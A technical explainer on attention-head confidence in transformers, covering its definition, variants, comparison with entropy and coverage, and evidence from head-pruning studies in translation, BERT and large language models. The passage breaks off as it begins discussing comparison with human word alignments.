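# Attention-head confidence as a test of whether a model has learned which inputs matter

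## What attention-head confidence measures

Attention-head confidence measures how narrowly an attention head concentrates on single positions of its input. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current systems for translation, speech recognition and text generation. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions of a sequence. Its confidence is the largest of these weights, averaged over many tokens. The score is close to 1 if the head puts nearly all its weight on one position each time, and close to 0 if it spreads its weight thinly over a long sentence.

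Voita, Talbot and colleagues defined the measure in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), while working out which heads a translation model can do without. Other researchers have used it, or a similar measure, to choose the head that links text to sound in speech synthesis, to time the words in a recording, and to pick out bad translations. It is attractive partly because it needs no labelled data or retraining, only attention weights that the model computes anyway. Researchers hope that sharp attention shows that a model has learned which parts of its input correspond to which parts of its output. They call this correspondence "alignment", in a sense unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

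Attention-head confidence describes the weights inside one head, not the probability that the model gives to its answer, so the name is a little misleading. A model can spread its probability over many possible next words while many of its heads each concentrate their attention on a few tokens.

### From queries and keys to weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, a token's vector takes in information from others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, in which each attention head works as follows. The head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value vector. It then scores every position j for token i by taking the dot product of token i's query with the key at j, which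 is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights αᵢⱼ are all positive and sum to 1 for a given token i. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

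A head can be sharp simply because its scores are on a large scale. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three positions into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the weights to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The ranking of the positions stays the same, and the weights are sharper only because the gaps between scores are larger. Transformers divide the dot product of each query and key by √dₖ to limit this effect. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and softmax would often put almost all the weight on one position before the model had learned anything. They suspected that this harms training because it makes the gradients extremely small.

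Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. It then joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The 2017 base model has eight heads in each attention layer and six layers in its encoder, so the encoder has 48 heads.

### Self-attention, cross-attention and alignment

A translation transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. In encoder self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, so a weight links one source word with another. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, so a weight links a word of the translation with a word of the source. The decoder also applies self-attention to the tokens written so far, with a mask that blocks later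 positions. This mask affects confidence because the first position can attend only to itself, so its largest weight is 1 whatever the head has learned.

Voita and colleagues defined confidence for encoder self-attention, but only cross-attention connects input with output. A sharp head in the encoder might link each verb to its object, or each word to the word before it. These links are useful to know about, but they are not alignments between input and output. Behnke and Heafield, in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, later applied the measure to all the heads of a translation model, including cross-attention, and described a confident head as one that routinely makes strong alignments. The idea of alignment comes from an older way of interpreting attention, not from the formula.

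Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a translation model three years before the transformer. They proposed treating the attention weight αᵢⱼ as the probability that output word i is a translation of source word j. Older translation systems used hard alignments, in which two words are either linked or not. Attention weights give a soft alignment, in which one output word can draw on several source words in different proportions. In their English-to-French examples, most of the heavy weights lay along the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same order. The weights could also follow changes in word order. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it skipped ahead to "Area" for "zone", then moved back one word at a time for the rest of the phrase.

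In speech recognition, the input is divided into short slices of sound called frames, and an alignment matches each word to its frames. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, looked for such alignments in the cross-attention of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They point out that a recogniser does not in principle need an accurate internal alignment to get the words right, so a good transcript does not prove that one exists. A head's largest attention weight can also be small even when its alignment is perfect. If a word lasts for 20 frames and a head spreads its attention evenly over exactly those frames, the largest weight is only 0.05.

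The same idea is used outside language. *Fuse3D* (2026), a system that generates 3D objects from several images, uses cross-attention to match regions of an image with cells of a 3D grid. The paper includes attention maps for all 16 heads of one layer. Heads 1, 5 and 13 gave sharp regions in the right place, while others were diffuse or noisy, so the developers kept those three and summed their scores. They chose heads for both focus and location, but confidence measures only focus.

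### The formula and its variants

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, wrote the definition as a formula and used it for self-attention and cross-attention alike:

conf = (1/|I|) Σᵢ maxⱼ αᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the |I| attending tokens, and j runs over the positions they can attend to. A head's confidence is the largest weight in each row of its attention matrix, averaged over the rows.

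The attention weights in a row with n positions average 1/n, so the largest must be at least 1/n. Confidence therefore ranges from 1/n to 1, and its minimum falls as sentences get longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.25 on a sentence of four tokens and 0.02 on a sentence of fifty. Kim and colleagues found that the pattern of scores across heads changed with sentence length, which they attributed to the maximum weight being inversely proportional to length. That relationship holds exactly only for heads that spread their attention evenly. A head that always puts 0.9 on the next word scores 0.9 at any length, so longer sentences lower the scores of diffuse heads but not those of sharp ones. The gap in confidence between two heads can therefore widen just because the test sentences are longer.

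A head's confidence score also depends on how it is averaged. Voita and colleagues average over all the tokens in a set of sentences, while Kim and colleagues compute a score for each sentence and then average the scores. If a head's mean largest weight is 0.8 on a 5-token sentence and 0.4 on a 45-token sentence, averaging over tokens gives 0.44 and averaging over sentences gives 0.6.

Some published definitions of confidence measure different quantities. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023), which looks for ways to rank network designs without training them, lists two formulas for confidence. One takes the maximum of the softmax weights, as Behnke and Heafield do. The other, which the paper credits to Voita and colleagues, takes the maximum of the head's output, which depends on the value vectors and can exceed 1. The paper then averages over all heads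 to get one score for the entire network. Averaging discards much of the information relevant to this report, because a network with a few very sharp heads and many diffuse ones can score the same as one whose heads are all moderately sharp.

A head's confidence score depends on the choice of test sentences as well as their length. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread about HeadVis, a tool for viewing what attention heads do, cites earlier findings that a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset. A score measured on one set of sentences may therefore not carry over to other text.

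### What to do with the end-of-sentence token

Translation systems append a special symbol to mark the end of each sentence, and heads can put weight on it as on any other token. Voita and colleagues exclude this symbol when they take a head's maximum attention weight, because they don't consider it a real token. Excluding it can reverse the ranking of two heads by confidence.

Suppose head A puts 0.6 of its attention on the end-of-sentence token, 0.3 on one word and 0.1 on another, while head B puts 0.5 on each word. Keeping the token gives head A a largest weight of 0.6. Dropping it gives 0.3 if the other weights stay the same, or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if they are rescaled to sum to 1. Head B's largest weight is 0.5 in all three cases, so head A is the more confident of the two unless the token is dropped without rescaling.

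Voita and colleagues do not say whether they rescale. They describe the average of the maximum weight "excluding the end of sentence symbol", which best fits the plain version, the one that gives 0.3. The difference affects how to interpret their finding that every head that tracks a neighbouring word averages above 0.8. In the plain version, this means that on average more than four-fifths of the head's attention goes to one real token. With rescaling, it would mean more than four-fifths of the attention not given to the special token, which might be very little. A head with 0.99 on the end-of-sentence token, 0.009 on one word and 0.001 on another would score 0.9 after rescaling, though it gives almost no attention to either word.

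Dropping the special token without rescaling removes the lower limit of 1/n, so a head that sends all its attention to that token scores 0. That seems right if the aim is to find heads that link words to words. Neither the formula of Kim and colleagues nor the description by Behnke and Heafield mentions any exclusion, so their scores may not be comparable with the 2019 scores.

### The maximum compared with entropy

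The maximum ignores how a head distributes the rest of its attention. Entropy, the most common alternative, takes in every weight. For a set of weights a₁ to aₙ that sum to 1, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

and it runs from 0 bits, when all the weight falls on one position, to log₂ n bits, when every position gets the same. Low entropy means sharp attention, so the scale points the opposite way from confidence. Its upper limit also grows with the length of the sentence. Araabi, Niculae and Monz, in *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, deal with this by dividing by log₂ n, which puts sentences of all lengths on a scale from 0 to 1.

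Yeh and colleagues use another related measure, the row norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a row. It is 1 when all the weight falls on one position and 1/√n when the weight is spread evenly over n positions. The Rényi entropy of order 2, H₂ = −log₂ Σⱼ aⱼ², equals minus twice the base-2 logarithm of the row norm.

The maximum, the row norm and Shannon entropy stand in a fixed order:

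−log₂ (max aⱼ) ≤ H₂ ≤ H

The left-hand inequality holds because Σⱼ aⱼ² is an average of the weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its own size, and an average cannot exceed the largest item. The right-hand inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. H is the average of −log₂ aⱼ, H₂ is −log₂ of the average of aⱼ, and because −log₂ is convex, the first is never below the second. The sum of squares is also at least the square of the largest weight, so H₂ is at most twice −log₂ of the maximum. Confidence and the row norm therefore cannot differ much on a single token. The maximum sets no such upper limit on Shannon entropy.

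Two heads can have the same maximum attention weight but different entropies. For example, one head might split its attention evenly over two positions, (0.5, 0.5), while another puts 0.5 on one position and 0.0625 on each of eight others. For both, −log₂ of the maximum is 1 bit, but the Rényi entropies are 1 bit and 1.83 bits, and the Shannon entropies are 1 bit and 2.5 bits. The measures can also rank heads differently. A head with 0.6 on one position and 0.05 on each of eight others has a higher maximum than the even split, so it is more confident by that measure, but its Shannon entropy is 2.17 bits, more than double. The maximum is the better guide if a user wants one dominant position, and entropy is better if the user wants little attention spread elsewhere.

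A low score on either scale is hard to interpret. *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that near-uniform attention may mean that the model failed to find the useful elements, perhaps because the model is weak or because the data contains nothing useful. The survey also speculates that either high entropy or the presence of weights above some threshold might go with a higher chance of success. These conditions are nearly opposite, since large weights lower entropy. Whether sharper attention makes success more or less likely was evidently not settled, and it has to be tested in each case.

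### Four heads and one sentence

A small example shows the difference between sharpness and correctness. A model translates the English sentence "the man has left", followed by a full stop, into the French words "l'", "homme", "est" and "parti", which correspond in order to "the", "man", "has" and "left". The example omits the French full stop and the end-of-sentence symbol to keep the arithmetic short. For each French word, a cross-attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the five source positions. Four heads do this as follows, each spreading its remaining 0.1 evenly over the other positions.

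- The word head puts 0.9 on the right source word each time.
- The neighbour head puts 0.9 on the position just after the right one, so that "l'" attends to "man" and "parti" to the full stop.
- The full-stop head puts 0.9 on the full stop each time.
- The phrase head puts 0.45 on each word of the right two-word phrase, "the man" for the first two French words and "has left" for the last two.

Adding up the columns of each attention matrix gives the attention that every source position receives in total.

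| Head | Confidence | Right word has the largest weight | the | man | has | left | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.90 | 4 of 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour | 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Full-stop | 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 |
| Phrase | 0.45 | 4 of 4, each tied with its partner | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

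One head that is always right and two that are always wrong have the same confidence score. All three also have the same entropy, 0.67 bits. The phrase head has the lowest confidence, 0.45, and the highest entropy, 1.53 bits, although 90% of its attention falls where a translator would want it.

A translator sometimes needs more than one source word to choose a single word in the translation. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss an example in which their model translated "the man" as "l' homme". French has several words for "the", and the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. Linking "l'" only to "the" would therefore leave out necessary information, and they count it as a strength of soft alignment that the model could draw on both English words. A translator also needs "left" to choose "est", because French forms the past tense of most verbs with "a". Confidence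 gives a head a lower score for spreading its attention across these words, even though the translation requires it.

Real models can behave like the full-stop head. *Confidence through Attention* (Rikters and Fishel, 2017) shows a translation that has almost nothing to do with its source. The source reported 71 traffic accidents in Latvia, and the output was about the European Year of Intercultural Dialogue. In the attention matrix, the full stop at the end of the source had strong links to several unrelated output words. Leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol, as Voita and colleagues do, would not exclude this case, because a full stop is an ordinary token.

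### Attention received by each source word

The column totals in the table do distinguish the full-stop head from the other three. Each total is the attention an input position receives over the whole output, which researchers call coverage. In a translation that uses every source word about once, each total should be near 1. Rikters and Fishel turn this into a penalty, −(1/J) Σⱼ log(1 + (1 − cⱼ)²), where cⱼ is the total for source token j and J is the number of source tokens. The penalty is 0 when every token receives exactly 1, and it falls below 0 when any token receives less or more. With natural logarithms, the full-stop head gets −0.88, and the other three get between −0.11 and −0.12. The mistranslation about traffic accidents scored −0.90, compared with −0.10 for a good translation that they show beside it. They acknowledge that the target of 1 is a simplification, because some words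 are correctly translated as two or three words and others as none.

Kim and colleagues use a variant of coverage that squares each column total and adds up the squares. The totals always sum to the number of output tokens, so this figure is smallest when every position receives the same amount of attention and largest when one position receives all of it. In the example it is about 3.8 for the word, neighbour and phrase heads and 13.0 for the full-stop head. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as showing whether attention has reached the whole input, but in the formula as printed, a high value means that attention is concentrated on few positions. This makes it harder to interpret their finding that the measure is a better guide than confidence to which cross-attention heads a model can do without.

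Yeh and colleagues combine the two considerations by adding the norms of the columns to the norms of the rows. The column norms raise a head's score if it attends to each position at one point in the output and not at others. In the example, the total is 7.3 for both the word head and the neighbour head, 5.6 for the full-stop head and 5.2 for the phrase head.

The two heads tie because the neighbour head's attention matrix is the word head's with its columns reordered, and confidence, entropy, the norms and these coverage scores don't depend on which source word each column represents. Telling the heads apart requires human-annotated word alignments in translation, and a record of when each word was spoken in speech. Coverage does rule out heads that put all their attention on one token. Araabi and colleagues use a similar check in training. Rewarding only sharp attention could lead a head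 to put all its weight on one token of the sentence, so they add a second term that favours an even spread of attention when averaged over all the words.

### Whether the model uses what the head finds

A head that puts most of its weight on the right word may still contribute little to the output. A head's output is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their attention weights, and confidence measures only the weights. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a position whose value vector has length 5. The first position adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.5. The attention map shows the head focused on the first position, although most of its output comes from the second. In some models, tokens called attention sinks receive a lot of attention but contribute little.

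The learned matrix that follows the heads can shrink a head's output further, and other heads in the layer may supply the same information. Evaluating a head therefore involves three separate questions: whether its attention is sharp, whether it falls on the right position, and whether the model depends on what the head takes from there. Confidence measures sharpness directly. Checking the position requires an outside reference, and testing dependence requires an experiment, such as removing the head and measuring how much worse the output becomes.

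## Confident heads in translation encoders, and what happens when heads are removed

Voita and colleagues reasoned that a translation probably depends on confident heads, which usually give most of their attention to one token. They then studied the importance of heads without using confidence, by tracing how much each head contributes to the model's output and by training models to work with as few heads as possible.

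Their transformers had 48 encoder heads and translated English into Russian, German and French. They trained one model per language, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly translation competition, so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. They also trained an English-to-Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles.

### Tracing the output back to the heads

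Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the credit for an output among the parts of a network that produced it. It starts from the model's score for its top-ranked next word, before the softmax. It splits this score among the neurons that fed directly into it, in proportion to their contributions, then splits each neuron's share, called its relevance, among that neuron's inputs, and so on back through the layers. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 because one input added 3 and another subtracted 1. The first input gets 3/2 of the neuron's relevance and the second gets −1/2. The shares add up to the neuron's relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

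Voita and colleagues stopped the process at the encoder layer they wanted to examine. They added up the relevance of the neurons in each head's output, scaled the sums within the layer, and averaged them over every word the model generated for a set of development sentences. The scores can be used to compare heads only within the same layer. They are also approximate, because the rules for splitting relevance leave out the network's non-linear activation functions.

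In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues write that this ranking agrees with confidence "to a reasonable extent", with one clear exception in the first layer. They base this on two side-by-side heatmaps and give no correlation coefficient. Because the confidence heatmap covers only the subtitle model, the original evidence that confident heads are important is a visual comparison of 48 heads in that model.

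### What the confident heads attend to

Many of the most confident heads are positional, which Voita and colleagues define as putting the largest weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the word just before or just after the current one. These heads had average largest weights above 0.8, and they largely matched the heads that relevance propagation ranked highest.

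A second group of heads tracks grammatical relations. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran an automatic parser on 50,000 English sentences held out from training and counted how often each head's largest weight linked two words in a given relation. Many relations usually hold between words a fixed distance apart, so a head could score well without tracking grammar. They therefore compared the heads with a baseline that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head and the baseline for the two English-to-Russian models.

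| Attention from → to | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

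The evidence for syntactic heads is strong for objects, where the best WMT head finds the object of a verb 78% of the time against a baseline of 41%. It is weak for adjectives, which are mostly right next to their nouns. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if it beats the baseline by at least 10%, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or a proportion of the baseline. The difference matters only for adverbs, where three of the four heads pass if 10% means a proportion of the baseline and none pass if it means percentage points.

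The subtitle model finds subjects much more easily than the WMT model does. Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because subtitles contain more "I" and "you". About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, so a model translating subtitles has to use the subject more often to choose the right verb ending.

The exception in the first layer is a head that points to rare words. In all four models, relevance propagation ranked one first-layer head far above the others. In the subtitle model, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences. But its average largest weight was low in the subtitle model, so deleting first-layer heads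 based on confidence would have made the most important one an early candidate.

All these links connect one English word to another. Voita and colleagues measured confidence only in encoder self-attention, so they did not test whether a confident head aligns the input with the output.

A head with a clear grammatical role may not matter much for the task that role seems to serve. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied translation models that use surrounding sentences to resolve ambiguities. They computed, for 50 linguistic phenomena, how the model's preference for the right translation would change if a head attended more to the relevant pair of words. A head's average attention to a relation did not necessarily relate to how well the model performed. They think the models learned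 redundant heads that can do the same job. Some other heads improved the output when made to attend to many different relations.

### Closing heads with gates

To find out how many heads a model needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the sentence. A gate of 0 removes the head. They wanted to penalise the model for every gate that was not 0, but a count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, and training by gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly. So they made each gate random. During training, the model draws each gate from a distribution with some probability of landing on exactly 0 and some of landing on exactly 1, and it learns the shape of that distribution. The training objective becomes

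L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

where the first term is the ordinary translation loss and the sum is the expected number of open gates. A larger λ closes more of them. The gates settled close to fully open or fully closed, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer with some heads missing.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and continued training with the gates in place. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed encoder heads. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English-to-Russian WMT model's score by only 0.15 BLEU, and removing 44 of 48 lowered the subtitle model's score by 0.25.

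The heads that survived were mostly the ones with recognisable roles. A subtitle model with 17 encoder heads left still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. Positional heads are confident and tend to survive, which supports the link between confidence and importance. The support is only indirect, because Voita and colleagues never removed heads in order of confidence.

Training continued while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could also change. Some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as other heads were removed. The experiment therefore shows which functions the model needs, but is less informative about which heads the original model relied on. Pruning a model also worked better than training one with few heads from the start. Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder. One heavily pruned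 version kept 26 heads and scored 28.90 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

This larger experiment also shows that encoder heads are the most expendable. The most lightly pruned WMT model matched the full model's BLEU score while keeping 14 of 48 encoder heads and 30 of 48 cross-attention heads. Voita and colleagues had measured confidence on the encoder heads but not on the cross-attention heads, which link the two languages.

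### Three cheap scores in a five-language model

Kim and colleagues applied confidence to cross-attention and removed heads in order of confidence. They used a public model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English, with 96 encoder self-attention heads and 48 cross-attention heads. To find out whether some heads serve only one language, they tested the model on talks that existed in all five source languages. They did not retrain the model after removing heads, so their experiment tests more directly what the trained model uses.

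They compared confidence with two other scores that need only the attention weights. The first is variance, which measures how far a head's attention spreads along the sentence. For each token i, they compute the average position that it attends to, μᵢ = Σⱼ j αᵢⱼ, and then

var = −Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (μᵢ − j)²

The minus sign gives focused heads a higher score. Unlike confidence, variance depends on where the attended words are. A head that splits its attention for a token evenly between positions 3 and 4 has a spread of 0.25, while one that splits it evenly between positions 1 and 11 has a spread of 25. The largest weight is 0.5 in both cases. Variance suits phrases, whose words are usually close together, but it penalises a head that links a verb to a distant particle. In the model, variance and confidence gave high scores to mostly the same heads, but variance also gave one to the first self-attention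 head in every layer.

The other score is the squared form of coverage described earlier:

cov = Σⱼ (Σᵢ αᵢⱼ)²

For comparison, Kim and colleagues also ran a search based on translation quality. They masked each head in turn, translated the 1,771 development sentences, and permanently masked the head whose absence did the least damage to BLEU. They then repeated this with the remaining heads. For 96 heads, the search takes 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 4,656 translations of the whole set for each language, while computing confidence takes a single pass through the data.

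They could remove about 30% of the heads of either type without much loss in BLEU. That is far less than the 79% of encoder heads that Voita and colleagues removed, probably in large part because the remaining heads here had no chance to adapt. All three scores did better than removing heads at random, and the search did better than all three. Confidence was the best score for encoder self-attention, which has nothing to do with alignment between languages. Coverage was the best for cross-attention, where confidence might have reflected alignment.

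The coverage result is difficult to interpret because the printed formula, as noted earlier, rises when attention piles up on a few words. Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote why variance has a minus sign, but coverage has none, either in the formula or in the appendix that discusses it. If they removed the lowest-scoring heads first, as they say, they kept the heads that repeatedly attend to the same source words and deleted the ones that spread their attention over the whole sentence. Yet they explain the success of coverage by saying that it measures whether the model has attended to the whole input. Either the experiment used a sign that the paper leaves out, or this explanation is backwards. If the sign was left out, the useful cross-attention heads work through the source much as a word aligner would, but if the explanation is backwards, they could even resemble the full-stop head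 in the earlier example.

Coverage and variance also give more influence to long sentences, because they are sums over tokens, while confidence is an average. With 10 source words and 10 output words, coverage can range from 10 to 100. With 40 of each, it can range from 40 to 1,600, so a few long sentences can largely determine a head's average score.

None of the scores revealed heads that specialise in one language, and the same heads ranked highest for all five. The search found a few exceptions. For example, masking one cross-attention head improved translation from Korean by only 0.03 BLEU but reduced BLEU for the other languages by up to 0.5. The model can therefore depend on a head more for some languages than for others, even when the pattern of sharpness across its heads looks the same.

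### Removing the sharpest heads from BERT

Most researchers who remove heads now work on general language models, which have no separate encoder for a source sentence and no cross-attention. They usually measure sharpness by entropy. Their work shows how important heads are and provides little evidence about alignment, but it tests the original guess on many more models and tasks.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, removed heads from BERT, a text encoder. One method removes the sharpest heads first. If sharp heads are important, this should hurt performance more than removing heads at random. Another method uses gradients to estimate how much removing each head would change the loss, and removes the heads with the smallest estimates. The table shows the average score on eight language-understanding tasks, where the full model averages 86.80.

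| Heads removed | At random | Sharpest first | Lowest gradient score first | Lowest combined score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

At 30%, removing the sharpest heads was clearly worse than removing heads at random, and it was worse on six of the eight tasks, which supports the guess. The other two rows are less convincing. At 10%, removing the sharpest heads was slightly better than random removal, so the top of the ranking seems to include heads that BERT does not need. At 50%, it was better than random removal on five tasks, and the lower average comes from large losses on the other three, which involve judging grammaticality, paraphrase and similarity of meaning. The comparison also does not include removing the most diffuse heads first, which would matter most to someone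 using confidence as a guide.

The last column combines the gradient score with sharpness:

α × gradient score + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy)

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It did better than gradients alone at every level, and on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, it improved average accuracy by up to 10.54%. Choi and colleagues argue that two heads can have similar gradient scores although one focuses on a decisive word and the other spreads its attention widely, so entropy adds information. They chose α separately for each task and each level of removal, however. An α near 1 gives almost the same ranking as gradients alone, so with this much tuning the combined score could hardly do much worse. The improvement at 50% is still large enough that sharpness probably does add something.

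In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) compared entropy with a different gradient score on BERT and three related models. They multiply the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value matrices, and recompute the score after every removal. This score did better than entropy on all four models. With about 20% of its heads left, BERT classified 90.08% of financial texts correctly, down from 96.82%.

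This result is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems, because Guo and Sheridan computed entropy only once, on the full model, so their own method had the advantage of fresh scores as well as a different formula. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the ranking, describing low-entropy heads as the important ones in their introduction but calling high-entropy heads the most informative in their list of methods. This inconsistency probably does not affect the result, since they ran the entropy ranking both ways and the gradient score outperformed both.

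### Sharp heads that a language model can do without

In large language models, sharp attention to the symbol that marks the beginning of the text is a sign that a head is expendable. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored heads by the average weight they put on this symbol. Unless the confidence measure leaves the symbol out, a head's confidence is at least as high as this score, because the largest weight in a row is at least as large as the weight on any particular position. For example, a head that gives the symbol an average weight of 0.9 has a confidence of at least 0.9.

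Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing the highest-scoring heads made almost no difference. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, and in some cases lowered accuracy. They then removed many high-scoring heads together. At a removal rate of 12.5%, average accuracy over eight tests fell from 0.648 to 0.641 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 on Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the heads were not entirely useless. Even so, this method preserved average accuracy better than two standard methods based on the size of weights and activations.

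The findings on BERT and on these models are compatible if what a head attends to matters as well as how sharply it attends. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence symbol when they computed confidence. Anyone who applies the measure to a current language model would similarly need to exclude the first token, or some of the least useful heads may rank highest.

Leaving out one token does not solve the whole problem. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding heads that do nothing, on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They included low entropy as a possible sign of inactivity, the opposite of the original guess about confidence. For each input, they set the output of the selected heads to zero and checked how many they could silence before accuracy on MMLU fell by more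 than 1%. Low entropy was not the best score for any of the 14 models. For eight of them, the best score was the length of a head's output vector compared with the average in its layer, which depends on the value vectors as well as the weights.

Scoring heads by their average attention weight on the first token identified 4.6% of them as safe to silence, on average, and the best of the other scores identified 12.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the other scores, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best of eleven scores for each model and compared it with a single one. The attention-based score was also unstable. Selecting 15% of heads in one OLMo model required an average-weight threshold of 0.077 on one benchmark and 0.265 on another, while the thresholds for output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 across three benchmarks.

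### Equal sharpness, unequal importance

The cleanest counterexample comes from *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied TabPFN-2.5, a small model that works on tables of numbers and has only three heads in each layer for comparing columns. When the model predicted a × b + c from examples, two of the three heads in the first layer were equally sharp, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one of them changed the model's predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any head in any later layer, while removing the other had almost no effect. This pair is enough to show that a sharp head isn't necessarily important, but the paper used only two artificial datasets, which is too few to say how common such pairs are.

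Sharpness may be a better guide for tasks that require finding one particular item. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) studies models that combine attention layers with layers that process text in sequence and keep a running summary. One of these models, Jamba, has 32 heads in each attention layer. Michalak and Abreu kept only the five with the lowest entropy and report that the model could still find a fact hidden in a long text almost perfectly. With no attention, it failed completely. On MMLU, the model scored 6 points below the full version with five heads and about 42 points below with none.

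On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, keeping the five sharpest heads was, by contrast, slightly worse than having no attention at all. Michalak and Abreu take this as a hint that choosing heads by entropy sometimes keeps the wrong ones, which then add noise. Their main experiments varied the number of sharp heads but did not compare them with the same number of random ones, so another set of five might also have been enough to find the hidden fact.

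Sharp heads also seem useful for showing which parts of an image a model relied on. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method for making saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a model's output. Maps made from the sharpest quarter of heads did better than maps made from all heads, and maps from the most diffuse quarter did worse. The test adds or deletes parts of the image in the order given by the map and records how the model's output changes. This evaluates the maps, and a head can help make a good map even if the model doesn't need that head.

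Some researchers now decide which heads to remove by measuring the damage directly instead of using attention weights. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by how much the model's prediction error rises when that head is masked. This resembles the first round of the search that Kim and colleagues ran, without the thousands of repetitions. It still takes far more computation than measuring confidence, since a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads to mask one by one. Masking can also cause a huge error on a few examples, so the method uses the masked model's median error across examples to keep these from distorting the ranking.

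## Translation attention compared with human word alignments

Removing a head shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the head attends to the right words. To check its attention, researchers compare cross-attention with word alignments that people made by hand. For each word of the translation, they take the source word with the largest attention weight and see whether an annotator linked the two.

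### How to score an alignment

Annotators read a sentence beside its translation and link the words that correspond. They mark clear links as "sure" and ambiguous ones as "possible". A widely used German-English set from RWTH Aachen University has 508 sentence pairs and 10,534 links, 91% of them sure.
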